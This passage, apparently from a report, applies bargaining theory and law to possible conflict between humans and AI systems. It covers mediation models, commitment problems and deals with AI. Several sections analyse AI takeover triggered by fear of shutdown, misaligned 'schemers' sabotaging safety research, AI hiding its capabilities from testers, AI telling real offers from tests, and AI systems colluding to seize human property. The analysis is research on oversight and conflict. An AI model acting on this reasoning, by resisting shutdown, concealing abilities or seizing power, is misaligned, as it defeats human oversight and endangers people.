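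A further assumption is that war destroys the same fraction of what each side values. If a war would destroy 60 per cent of all property but only 10 per cent of the data centres, an AI that cared only about computers and was certain to win would keep 90 per cent of what it wanted, so it would prefer war to an equal split. The losses have to exceed half of what each agent values, and a court may not know what that is. Different values can also make settlement easier, since people could take the farmland and the AI the data centres. But to arrange this, the court would need to know who wanted what, and each side might exaggerate its interest in whatever the other wanted most.

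Fearon explicitly excludes parties that enjoy fighting for its own sake from his argument. The taste for harm that can defeat any fine is also a problem here. Suppose an agent loses w units of value for every unit the other side holds. An equal split of 100 is worth 50 − 50w to it. If war leaves 40 and the agent is sure to win, war is worth 40, so the agent fights if w is above 0.2. A fairly mild dislike of the other side is therefore enough to defeat the guarantee, even though war destroys 60 per cent of the prize. If w is above 1, the agent would choose war over an equal split even with a 50 per cent chance of winning, because it would welcome the destruction.

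### Why an arbitrator sometimes lets war happen

When no contract can guarantee peace, a court can still try to make war as rare as possible. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how an arbitrator should do this. The arbitrator can enforce a division on parties that agree to arbitration, but can't force them into it.

Suppose war destroys 30 per cent of the prize, half of all parties are strong, and a strong party always beats a weak one. An always-peaceful contract would require war to destroy a third, so some fighting is unavoidable. The best arbitrator gives each party the following shares:

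| | Opponent reports weak | Opponent reports strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Party reports weak** | 50 | 37.5 |
| **Party reports strong** | 62.5 | 50 half the time, war otherwise |

An honest weak party gets 43.75 on average. If it claims to be strong, it gets 62.5 from a weak opponent. Against a strong opponent, it gets 50 half the time, and the other half it loses a war and gets nothing. Across both kinds of opponent, lying also averages 43.75, so the weak party has no reason to lie. If the arbitrator always settled the dispute, lying would average 56.25 and every weak party would lie. Strong parties average 52.5, exactly what they would expect from fighting, so they are only just willing to take part.

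War breaks out in one dispute in eight, always between two strong parties. Both would be better off with 50 than with the 35 they can expect from fighting. The arbitrator knows this, but has to refuse to settle half of the disputes between strong parties so that weak parties have a reason to be honest. In practice, the arbitrator would do this by giving up on the talks. Hörner and colleagues find that if the arbitrator can't commit to this, the parties wouldn't agree to join any arbitration scheme in their model. A legal system can accept a one-in-eight risk of a lawsuit, but that risk is probably far too high for a conflict that could permanently disempower one side.

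A mediator can only make suggestions, which the parties are free to refuse. A strong party that knew its opponent was weak would refuse 62.5, because fighting would bring 70. The mediator can prevent this by keeping the reports confidential. When a strong party faces a weak one, the mediator suggests 70–30 five times in eight and 50–50 otherwise, which gives the strong party the same 62.5 on average.

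A strong party will accept 70 because it couldn't do better by fighting. If the mediator suggests 50, the strong party can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. It should put the chance of a weak opponent at three in seven, which makes fighting worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, so it has no reason to refuse. The mediator settles seven disputes in eight, the same proportion as the arbitrator, and Hörner and colleagues prove that the two proportions are equal throughout their model.

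The result is surprising because it implies that the power to enforce a settlement adds nothing. It depends on the mediator meeting each side privately, because the parties would otherwise learn each other's strength. It also depends on what the parties don't know about each other. Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in this kind of mediation when the parties are unsure of each other's costs.

Failed talks can also change the war that follows. In Hörner and colleagues' model, what a party learns during arbitration doesn't affect how it fights afterwards. Balzer and Schneider (2019) drop this assumption in *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration*. Parties then have more reason to protect their secrets and mislead each other, so the arbitrator has to plan what each side will know if the talks fail. An AI might enter arbitration partly to find out how people would defend themselves.

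An enforcer could do more if it were strong enough to stop the parties from fighting once they entered the process. Fey and Ramsay (2008) give an example in which only each side knows what war is worth to it. The two values always add up to less than the 100 at stake, because war is wasteful, and all such combinations are equally likely. If the parties can still fight after seeing the offer, no rule always keeps the peace without a subsidy. A third party strong enough to stop them can keep the peace by giving each side the amount it says war is worth, but penalizing both if the reports add up to 100 or more.

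Suppose war is worth 40 to a party and it reports 50. It gets 50 with probability 5/6, but with probability 1/6 the reports add up to too much and it loses 50. On average it gets about 33, less than the 40 from an honest report. The third party can even keep everything that peace saves. The scheme requires penalties that leave a party worse off than having no share of the prize would, so it faces the problem of judgment-proof parties discussed earlier. The third party must also be able to restrain whoever has to pay.

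### Rules that work whatever the parties believe

The mediator's calculation works only if everyone agrees that half of all parties are strong. A party that thought weak opponents were slightly more common would refuse an equal split and fight. This is a serious weakness in a rule for unfamiliar agents, whose beliefs may be as hard to discover as their goals.

A well-known alternative from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write such rules, is a dominant-strategy rule, under which no party can do better than to be honest, whatever the others do. The standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $100 to you, you should bid $100, even if you know nothing about the other bidders. Bidding more could only make you buy the painting for more than $100, and bidding less could only make you miss a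 chance to buy it for less than $100.

Dividing the prize according to known odds has the same advantage when only costs are secret, since any party with a positive cost of fighting should accept the division regardless of what it thinks about its opponent. Hidden strength is harder to handle because the value of fighting then depends on the other side's secret as well as one's own. The usual standard for such cases, which economists call ex post incentive compatibility, is somewhat weaker. It requires honesty to be each party's best choice whatever the others' types turn out to be, provided the others are honest too.

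In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris argue that economists usually assume too much common knowledge among the parties and the person designing the rules. They show that in some broad classes of problems, including those with unrestricted payments between the parties and the designer, a rule that works for all possible beliefs must meet the ex post standard. Such a rule doesn't always have to meet that standard when payments must balance, as they do when a court divides a fixed prize without outside money. The court might sometimes do better by also asking the parties what they believe, but it would then need to get them to answer honestly.

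The two-type example shows how much more destructive war has to be to achieve this robustness. If war destroys 29 per cent and everyone thinks half of all parties are strong, a strong party is just willing to accept an equal split. If it comes to think that 80 per cent of its possible opponents are weak, it expects about 59 from fighting and refuses. To satisfy a strong party whatever it believes about its opponent's type, the court has to allow for one that is certain its opponent is weak. That party expects to win 90 per cent of the time, so war has to destroy at least 44 per cent for it to accept half. If the court doesn't know the 90 per cent figure either, it has to allow for a party that is certain to win, and war then has to destroy at least half.

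### Mediation in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested whether people would behave as Hörner and colleagues' theory predicts. They ran 12 sessions with 12 participants each, mostly students in New York. Pairs bargained over 100 points, and if they failed to agree, only 70 were left. A strong player then took all 70 against a weak one, while players of equal strength got 35 each. In some sessions half of the players were strong, and in others a third were.

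In one part of each session, the two players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they sent private messages to a computer mediator, which followed the theoretically best rule. The experimenters displayed the rule on a screen throughout. The results were as follows:

| | Half of players strong | One-third of players strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak players who admitted it, direct talks** | 31% | 30% |
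| **Weak players who admitted it, computer mediator** | 57% | 64% |
| **Peaceful agreements, direct talks** | 57% | 49% |
| **Peaceful agreements, computer mediator** | 55% | 46% |
| **Peaceful agreements predicted with mediator** | 87.5% | 78% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not produce more peace. The small differences in peace between direct talks and the computer mediator were not statistically significant.

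Where half of the players were strong, the main problem was that strong players didn't trust the equal split. Those who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the computer's 50–50 offers. In theory, if everyone reports honestly, a strong player is indifferent between accepting an equal split and fighting. But when some weak players pretend to be strong, a strong player who is offered an equal split is more likely to be facing a weak opponent. Fighting then becomes the better choice, and the players who rejected these offers may have understood this.

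Even complete honesty would not guarantee the predicted amount of peace. A strong player who expects other strong players to reject equal offers will reject them too, because only a weak opponent would accept, and a strong player does better by fighting a weak opponent than by settling for half. Strong players can therefore reject every equal offer even when everyone is honest. Casella and colleagues found that the same mediation rule has equilibria with almost any frequency of peace between zero and the predicted maximum, so players may not reach the peaceful equilibrium even when one exists.

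When only a third of the players were strong, the mediator did not need to hide anyone's strength, so it did not have this weakness. But the rule punished claims of strength more heavily. The computer refused to mediate 228 times, compared with the 107 times it would have refused if all the weak players had been honest.

Most of these mistakes hardly reduced the players' earnings. About two-thirds of weak players earned at least 95 per cent of what they could have earned by responding perfectly to everyone else. Hörner and colleagues' rule makes weak players indifferent between honesty and lying, and strong players indifferent between settling and fighting, so small errors hardly affect a player's own earnings but can cause many more wars. An equal split leaves much more room for error when war destroys 60 per cent of the prize, since even a player certain to win would get a fifth less by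 refusing.

Casella and colleagues also let participants act as mediators, with no fixed rule to follow. These mediators earned 60 points if both players accepted their suggestion, 40 if they refused to mediate and 20 if a player rejected the suggestion. They achieved peace in 50 per cent of disputes when half of the players were strong and 40 per cent when a third were, somewhat less often than players did by talking to each other directly.

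## How law shapes what each side expects

In the mediation experiments, the same rule could produce a lot of peace or very little, depending on what players expected of one another. Whether trade keeps the peace between humans and an AI also depends on what each side expects. If lasting trade is worth more than 5000 to each side, peace is an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack.

Suppose a player values lasting trade at V and believes the other side will keep the peace with probability c. Trading is worth cV on average, because a player that trades while under attack gets nothing. Attacking is worth 5000c + 1000(1 − c). Trading is therefore better only if c is above 1000/(V − 4000).

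| Value of lasting trade | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5001 | 99.9% |
| 5500 | 67% |
| 6000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to predict which equilibrium players will choose. In a symmetrical game like this one, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to attack or keep the peace. Peace is risk-dominant only if V is above 6000. At 3 units a round, that takes more than 2,000 rounds of trade, compared with the 1,667 needed to make peace an equilibrium. If V is between 5000 and 6000, both sides would be better off at peace, but attacking is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

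Salib and Goldstein expect risk dominance to favour cooperation, and it does if trade is valuable enough. In their three-round example, however, it favours neither strategy. Each side gets 12 from trade, 10 from attacking alone, 2 from a mutual attack and 0 from being attacked while trying to trade. Against an opponent who is equally likely to attack or trade, both strategies average 6.

A penalty far too small to deter an attack by itself can still greatly reduce the confidence needed for peace. If V is 5001 and every attacker expects to lose 500, the required confidence falls from 99.9 per cent to about 50 per cent.

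Each side finds it harder to be confident of peace when it doesn't know the other's values. Suppose four in ten of the AI systems humans might face care so little about trade that they would attack regardless. Humans can then be at most 60 per cent confident of peace. If trade is worth 5500 to them, they need to be 67 per cent confident to keep the peace, so they attack. An AI that would have preferred to trade can foresee this, so it attacks too. If trade were worth 7000 to humans, they would need to be only 33 per cent confident and could take the risk.

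### Laws as focal points

Two people who have to meet in New York, but haven't agreed where, might both go to Grand Central station because it is the obvious place. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious solution a focal point. Several scholars think that law often works by creating one. Richard McAdams develops this idea in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) and has applied it to property disputes. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) also discusses this example. Two people claim the same land, and each wants it but would rather give way than fight. If both know of a rule that land belongs to whoever already occupies it, the occupier expects the rival to back down and the rival expects the occupier to stand firm. Neither then gains by ignoring the rule, even if nobody enforces it. Courts can help by establishing who was there first, since the rule is useless if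 the parties disagree about that.

Kaushik Basu, in *Prelude to Political Economy* (2000), and George Mailath, Stephen Morris and Andrew Postlewaite, in *Laws and Authority* (2001), take the idea further. The day after a legislature bans speeding, drivers can still speed, police officers can ignore them and judges can let them off. If police officers and judges count as players, the ban changes only what people expect of each other, not the moves available to them or the payoffs. So if drivers now obey the ban and police officers and judges enforce it, that pattern of behaviour must have been an equilibrium before the ban.

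This is consistent with the idea that fines change payoffs, because a fine in a payoff matrix is shorthand for what officials will do. It deters an attacker only if the attacker expects them to do it. Similarly, an AI could rely on a statute protecting its contracts only if it expected judges to apply the statute and everyone else to obey the judges. If judges and everyone else would each do better by ignoring the statute whatever others did, passing it would achieve nothing.

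### Why people join in punishing

Hadfield and Weingast think games in which coordination alone is enough are probably rare, because most laws depend on somebody punishing offenders at a loss to themselves. They model a society with rules but no police. Two buyers regularly pay a seller in advance, and the seller sometimes has a chance to cheat one of them. The buyers can respond only by not buying for a while.

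Suppose the goods sell for 100 and cost 60 to supply, and the seller has a discount factor of 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 60. If only the victim then boycotts the seller for a round, the seller loses 36 in discounted profit, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott, the loss rises to 72 and cheating no longer pays. But the other buyer has to give up a useful purchase to punish a wrong done to someone else. The buyers may not even agree on what counts as cheating, since a late delivery could ruin one of them and hardly matter to the other.

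A set of rules from an outside body, such as a merchants' guild or the village elders, can solve both problems. One buyer starts a boycott and announces which rules it is following. If the other buyer joins, the seller expects both to boycott it whenever it breaks those rules, so it stops breaking them. Each buyer then has a selfish reason to help the other. If one stayed out of a boycott, everyone would conclude that the rules no longer suited that buyer. The boycotts would end, and the buyer would lose its protection.

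The rules don't have to match either buyer's views closely. Suppose the goods are worth 150 to each buyer, the buyers are as patient as the seller, and the seller has a chance to cheat each of them in one round out of five. A buyer gains by joining a boycott if the rules cover more than about 7 per cent of the acts it considers wrong. The buyer who starts the boycott has to keep it up for longer and might end up alone. If that buyer thinks there is an even chance that the other will join, the rules have to cover about 31 per cent of the acts it considers wrong.

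Hadfield and Weingast use the model to explain why legal systems tend to have general rules, stable rules, and a final arbiter. The rules have to attract people with different interests, and they have to last long enough for future protection to outweigh what buyers lose by joining a boycott today. Without a final arbiter, buyers could honestly disagree about whether the seller had broken a rule, and nobody would know whether a buyer who stayed out of a boycott had given up on the rules or just read them differently.

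But the rules need to protect only the people whose help is needed to punish offenders. If a third buyer is a peasant whom the seller can do without, the other two buyers can keep order between themselves while the seller goes on cheating the peasant. An AI would be in a similar position if nobody needed its help to enforce the law. It would have more reason to expect fair treatment if courts and banks relied on AI systems to catch offenders.

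The model has only two buyers, so it doesn't show whether people in a large society would leave the punishing to others. A boycott also works only against someone who wants to keep trading, so it would not deter a seller who planned to get rid of the buyers.

### Doubts about whether law matters

Some scholars think law mostly reflects peace that exists for other reasons. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist scholar of international relations, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95) that institutions have little independent effect on how states behave. Realists point out that no world government can enforce international law, so states follow it only when they want to. Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that institutions can give states information and make their promises more credible.

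The theory of focal points suggests that both sides are partly right. A treaty adds no force of its own, and it can't keep the peace between states that would gain by attacking no matter what the other did. But if peace and war are both equilibria, self-interest alone doesn't determine which one the states reach, and a treaty might.

Salib and Goldstein add that humans and AI systems would not be dealing with each other in anarchy. Domestic law already influences AI companies, their users and the police, and Salib and Goldstein think it could have some effect on how a government used its army, even in a serious conflict with AI.

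Robert Ellickson found that close-knit neighbours rely mostly on informal norms. Taken to an extreme, this finding might suggest that people will start respecting AI systems' contracts as soon as they benefit from doing so, whatever the law says. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans and AI systems would still be in an assurance game, so they would need something to coordinate on.

Humans and a new kind of AI would lack the years of experience with each other that neighbours can rely on. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, law differs from custom because an identifiable body deliberately chooses its content. A legislature can therefore publish rules before the parties have had any dealings, whereas a custom needs time to develop.

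### The fear of being switched off

An AI's most important expectation about humans may be whether they will switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of value each round but faces a fixed chance of shutdown. The AI can take over by giving up some value once, after which nobody can shut it down. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds.

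Suppose the AI's discount factor is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent a round. Cooperating is then worth about 50 to the AI, and taking over is worth 99 minus any losses from the takeover. The AI does better by taking over if those losses are less than about 49. Saklakov argues that peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would do worse by taking over than by cooperating, since humans would otherwise foresee the attack and shut the AI down first.

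Saklakov concludes that AI systems need to be aligned with human values or tightly constrained. But the same formula allows peace with a misaligned AI that doesn't expect to be shut down. If the AI put the chance of shutdown at 0.1 per cent a round, cooperating would be worth about 91, and it would take over only if doing so cost less than 8. If it was sure it would never be shut down, it would not take over even at no cost, because it would lose a round's earnings and gain nothing. A promise not to shut the AI down, if the AI believed it, could therefore keep the peace as effectively as an expensive defence, though people would give up a way to stop an AI that turned out to be dangerous.

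In the model, the chance of shutdown is fixed, no matter how much humans trust the AI. In practice, people who suspected an AI would be quicker to switch it off, which would give it more reason to take over and so justify their suspicion. Low suspicion could sustain itself in the same way. The AI in the model also has only a defensive motive. In the matrix used throughout this report, an attacker also gains its victim's resources, and a promise of safety would not remove that incentive.

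### Granting rights early

Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could show their intentions by granting private-law rights before AI systems become dangerous. While AI systems are weak, humans could force them to work and keep everything they produce. Trading with them and sharing the proceeds would therefore be what economists call a costly signal, an action that someone who didn't intend to cooperate would be unlikely to take.

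Suppose an AI at first thinks humans are as likely to attack as to keep the peace. It also expects that peaceful humans would always grant early rights, and that hostile humans would do so one time in five, as a trick. If humans grant the rights, the AI should become about 83 per cent confident of peace. In the game of attack and trade, that is enough for it to trade if V is above 5200. But if hostile humans would always grant the rights too, perhaps because trade with weak AI systems is profitable anyway, the AI learns nothing from the grant. Salib and Goldstein accept that such trade might be profitable, but think it would still show AI systems that humans have something to gain from cooperation.

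One objection to early rights is that they might be hard to revoke. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably unite to remove the rights if an AI did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. This should reassure the public, but it weakens the signal to AIs, because an AI that had done nothing wrong might reasonably worry about losing its rights because of another AI's actions. It would have more reason to trust a law that let courts punish the guilty system and required them to leave the others alone.

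### Deals with AI systems that hide their goals

A legislature might take years to grant such rights, and an AI company might want an AI's cooperation sooner. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, bargaining with AI is still far outside mainstream debate, but a few researchers have worked out proposals in some detail.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AI systems that secretly work towards their own goals but have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining lasting power. Such an AI has poor alternatives to a deal with humans. Its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model, which may have quite different goals. It could sabotage safety research to help its successor take over, but it has no way to make the successor return the favour, whereas humans already exist and can negotiate with it.

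In the proposed deal, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging research and report any security flaws it knew about. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools could show whether the AI had done what it promised. Since an AI can't currently go to court, the foundation's trustees would make contracts on its behalf, and the AI would mainly have to trust them instead of the company.

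Lukas Finnveden (2025), in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, estimates how much more humans might have to offer an AI because of its doubts. Suppose humans sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources, but there is only an even chance that they will follow through, and the AI halves the value of the offer again because it can't be sure that the evidence is genuine. The offer is then worth about 12 per cent of future resources to the AI. This might dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, but humans would have to offer an enormous share of the future. With the same doubts, an AI with a 1 per cent chance of success would need an offer of only 4 per cent, which is a good reason to make deals early, while the chance of a successful takeover is still low.

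These figures assume that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to the AI as the last. A much smaller offer would satisfy an AI that is content with a millionth of the universe's resources. Finnveden thinks such an AI might expect to get that much even without a deal, because some people would probably want to reward an AI that had helped prevent a takeover.

Finnveden is more hopeful about making deals with AI systems whose goals differ from one another. These systems would find it hard to make credible promises among themselves, so humans might be able to make them a more believable offer. He considers an ambitious scheme in which a company sets aside 10 per cent of its shares to pay AI systems. He very roughly estimates that this would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a hundredth, for example from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

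Some companies have already made promises to their models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not promise to act on those preferences.

The value of a promise to preserve an AI depends on what the AI wants. When one of Finnveden's readers suggested never permanently turning off any AI, another replied that an AI stored in a vault can't fetch the coffee any more than a dead one can. Preservation might matter a lot to an AI that wants to survive or expects somebody to run it again, but it offers little to one that wants to finish a task now. One commenter also warned that companies may make long-term promises they won't have the power to keep, which would make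 later promises less credible.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that the parties can complete soon and verify. For example, a company could offer an AI some computing time this week and let it check that it received the time. Such an offer would be easier to believe than a promise about the distant future, but it would do less to satisfy an AI with very long-term goals.

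### Telling an offer from a test

Even a company that means to keep its word may struggle to convince an AI that an offer is real. Developers control almost everything a model sees, and they regularly put models in invented situations to test them. Redwood Research points out that an AI also takes a greater risk by negotiating than humans do. The humans may learn that it is misaligned, while the AI will normally forget the conversation. They could also erase its memory and repeat the negotiation until they learned what they wanted, without giving the AI anything in return.

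Models that change their behaviour when they detect a test may have good reason to treat an offer as a test. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* proposes using an AI's acceptance of a deal as evidence that it was scheming, so that researchers could study scheming in tests. This research might be useful, but a model that knew about it would have more reason to refuse a genuine offer.

Suppose a developer offers an AI something in return for revealing its goals. The AI expects to gain G by accepting if the offer is real and to lose L if it is a test. If it thinks the offer has a probability s of being real, it should accept only if sG is more than (1 − s)L. G therefore has to be more than L if developers make one test offer for every real one, and more than a hundred times L if they make a hundred. Raising the offer might not help, because, as Redwood Research notes, an implausibly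 generous offer can seem less credible.

Finnveden sees one reason for optimism, which is that an AI that developers could easily fool about the world would probably not be very dangerous, while an AI capable of taking over would probably be better at telling real evidence from fake. A company could make real arrangements to pay such an AI and show it the emails and recordings that document them. If the promised payment is small, this might be easier than forging all the evidence. One reader objects that a more dangerous AI could also exploit the trade, for instance by asking for scientific simulations that secretly helped it take over.

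A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* suggests giving the AI a demonstrably private scratchpad, where it could consider an offer without revealing that it is misaligned. Developers could also pay what they had offered even when the offer was a test. The AI would then have less need to work out which offers were real, because it would gain by accepting either kind. This would make tests more expensive, and some models might falsely claim to be misaligned to get the money, so developers would have to pay more for evidence than for a confession alone.

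## When a party can overpower the court

Fines, enforceable contracts and settlements all need an enforcer that can still act after someone breaks the rules. A court can make a large company pay because police officers, banks and other courts carry out its orders, and together they are far stronger than the company. A party that could defeat all of them would keep an agreement only while doing so served its goals better than breaking it. Agreements can also fail while a party is still gaining that much strength, because the weaker side can foresee this and act first.

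### A promise the stronger side won't keep

Fearon called this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some agreement to war, but one side will later have reason to break the agreement, and nothing can stop that side from doing so.

Suppose two sides, A and B, divide a prize of 100 every round. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, but from tomorrow on that probability drops to 0.2. War can happen at most once. The winner takes the prize every round from then on, but the damage permanently reduces it to 80. Both sides have the same discount factor, δ.

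If A attacks today, it expects 64 a round, or 64/(1 − δ) in total. B can offer at most the whole prize of 100 today. From tomorrow, B could get 64 a round by fighting, so it won't settle for less, which leaves A at most 36 a round. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 36δ/(1 − δ) to A, and war is worth more to A if δ is above 0.5625.

| Discount factor | A's payoff from attacking today | The most A can expect from peace |
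|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 136 |
| 0.9 | 640 | 424 |
| 0.99 | 6400 | 3664 |

The war is a waste for both. With a discount factor of 0.9, B expects 160 from fighting today. If B could bind itself to give A 70 in every round, A would get 700 and B would get 300. But tomorrow B will be able to take 64 a round by force, so it will have no reason to accept 30. A court stronger than B could hold B to the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares this to arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser has to accept the result.

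Patience makes A more likely to attack, because a patient A gives more weight to all the rounds in which it will be weak. In repeated trade, patience had the opposite effect, since partners kept the peace only if they cared enough about future rounds. So knowing that an agent is very patient isn't enough to tell whether it is safe to deal with.

Trade can still help deter A from attacking if war would end it. A would not attack at any discount factor if war permanently destroyed more than 37.5 per cent of each round's prize, and the lost trade counts towards that percentage.

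A slower change in strength also makes peace easier. If A's chance of winning falls by 0.1 a round, it takes six rounds to reach 0.2, and B can let A have the whole prize until then. With a discount factor of 0.9, that offer is worth about 660 to A, more than the 640 from attacking. If the change takes only five rounds, the same offer is worth 622, and A attacks.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining must break down whenever one side's power grows by more in a single round than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, B's payoff from fighting rises from 160 today to 640 tomorrow. The 640 is worth 576 today, so the growth is 416, which exceeds the saving of 200. Powell finds the same mechanism in wars where striking first gives an advantage and in disputes over things that make their owner stronger. Other researchers have used it to explain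 coups and civil wars.

### Power shifts between humans and AI

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI, with humans as the declining side. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help to build better AI. Any of these could change each side's chances in a war faster than the parties could adjust their agreements. Goldstein compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A human attack of this kind might only involve shutting an AI down, and an AI that expected it could strike first.

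Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would have less to bargain with afterwards, while one that humans allowed to improve itself a little could ask for more. Fearon made the same point about strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground is better placed to fight for the rest.

The two sides may also disagree about who would win a war. Goldstein points out that an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of its chances in one. Nobody has fought such a war before, and familiar weapons may not work, since a virus that kills people doesn't harm software. People who think AI is a tool that will always obey may see no need to bargain at all.

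Testing AI systems more carefully would help only if they showed what they could do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare, a capable AI gains by hiding its ability whenever it would lose less than (1 − η)V by hiding, where V is what it would gain by continuing and η is the chance that testers notice. If V is 100 and the chance of detection is 90 per cent, it still hides if it would lose less than 10 by doing so. This applies to AI systems with good intentions too, so hiding is not evidence of hostility. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt an AI should not depend on its capability alone.

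If war comes, its scale determines whether any legal order survives. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limited war is the better choice for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to choose it too.

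Human armies have often found limits that both sides could recognize, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so a rule like "spare the cities" might protect only humans. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions, and capping improvements in their abilities. A cap addresses the commitment problem most directly because it slows the shift in power. Territory would supply a boundary but also give AI systems a base that humans didn't control.

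States face a version of this problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reduce the risk of preventive war if its AI would let it easily overpower other countries. The proposals depend partly on methods for proving to a rival what an AI system will and won't do, and researchers haven't developed these methods yet.

### Restraining the strong without a stronger sovereign

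Kings and presidents command the police and the army, yet many of them obey the law. Barry Weingast offered an explanation in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can take property from either of two groups of citizens. Neither group can remove the ruler by itself, but the two can do it together, so a ruler who expects them to unite takes property from neither.

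The difficulty is getting one group to defend the other. Suppose resisting costs each group 1 and the ruler takes 3 from one of them. The other group saves 1 by not resisting, and the ruler may also offer it a share of what he takes. It has reason to help only if refusing would leave it unprotected later. If the ruler would then take 3 from each group in half of all future rounds, each would lose an average of 1.5 per round, and helping would be worthwhile with a discount factor above 0.4.

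The groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse, and Weingast thinks a constitution helps by stating this in advance. His main historical example is England in the 1680s. The Crown had acted against the Whigs with Tory support, but James II then threatened the Tories' interests too, and the two parties joined to remove him. The settlement that followed set out limits that both were prepared to defend.

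As long as a powerful AI needed the cooperation of others, such as electricity companies, chip makers and other AI systems, they might be able to stop it by refusing together, even if none could stop it alone. A king needs soldiers and taxpayers, but an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would be much less vulnerable to a general refusal to cooperate.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky study the enforcers' own incentives in *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020). In their model, ordinary people refuse to cooperate with enforcers who fail to punish offenders. If that cooperation is worth 10 a round to an enforcer with a discount factor of 0.9, the enforcer stands to lose future cooperation worth 90, and so will give up as much as 90 to punish an offender.

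Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the community should leave ordinary offenders to enforcers when the enforcers are effective, but has to punish offenders itself when they are not. If people also stopped cooperating with one another after each offence, effective enforcers would have less future cooperation to protect. In the example, if that cooperation were halved, they would accept a loss of no more than 45. An AI police force would fit this model if it needed something from the public. If it could get everything it needed from other AI systems, it would lose nothing when the public refused to cooperate.

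In both models the weaker parties can still hurt the stronger one. Canidio and Esteban (2020) examine what must be given up to keep that ability in *Optimal Political Institutions in the Shadow of Conflict*. In their model, two groups set up a common institution that tells each how to invest and then divides the output, but either can leave at any time and start a fight. Each group's prospects in the fight depend on what both have invested.

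In a simple version, each of two regions has 100 to spend on weapons or useful goods. If they go to war, each region's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons, and the winner takes whatever goods survive. Suppose war destroys 20 per cent of the goods. If the institution bans weapons, a region can get nearly 160 by secretly buying a few and attacking, compared with 100 from peace, so the ban fails. If the institution instead requires each region to spend about 15 on weapons, a region that breaks the rule and attacks can expect only about 85, which is no more than it would get from peace.

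| Share of goods that war destroys | Spending on weapons that keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 15 per region |
| 40% | about 2 per region |
| 50% or more | none |

Canidio and Esteban call this an "armed peace". The institution may also order the regions to produce goods that are more expensive but easier to destroy, so that an attacker would gain less. Sometimes no institution can keep the peace, because the precautions needed would leave too little to share. These results are best cases, since the model assumes that everyone knows everything relevant and that the institution always carries out its threats while it exists.

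If a treaty with an AI required humans to give up all means of defence, it could be worse than an expensive one that let them keep some. But those defences would have to work against the AI and keep working as it improved.

### Would AI systems defend everyone's property?

Powerful AI systems might uphold property law out of self-interest. Each would own things and make contracts, and if it helped to rob humans, it would weaken the rules that protect it from other AI systems. Hanson relied on this reasoning when he hoped that robots would use the same law among themselves as with people.

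The strength of this motive depends on how much people own. Let h be the human share of all wealth. If AI systems take it and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each one's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). But each must also weigh the chance, r, that the others will exclude it next and leave it with nothing. Joining in lowers its expected wealth only if r is greater than h. If people own 5 per cent of everything, a chance of just over 5 per cent is enough to deter an AI, but if they own half, it would have to think its own exclusion more likely than not.

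Past confiscations suggest that r can vary a great deal. The Portuguese Inquisition's seizures made foreigners wary of all Portuguese merchants, because they couldn't tell who would be next. But settlers in North America and Australia enforced property law carefully among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Few settlers feared losing their own land this way, since everyone could see who was a settler.

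The difference between humans and AI systems is at least as easy to see, so AI systems could agree to exclude humans without putting their own property in much doubt. Humans would then be in the position of the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's model. People might give AI systems more to lose from exclusion by forming economic ties with them. For example, if many AI systems had lent money to people, those systems would lose it when the borrowers lost everything.

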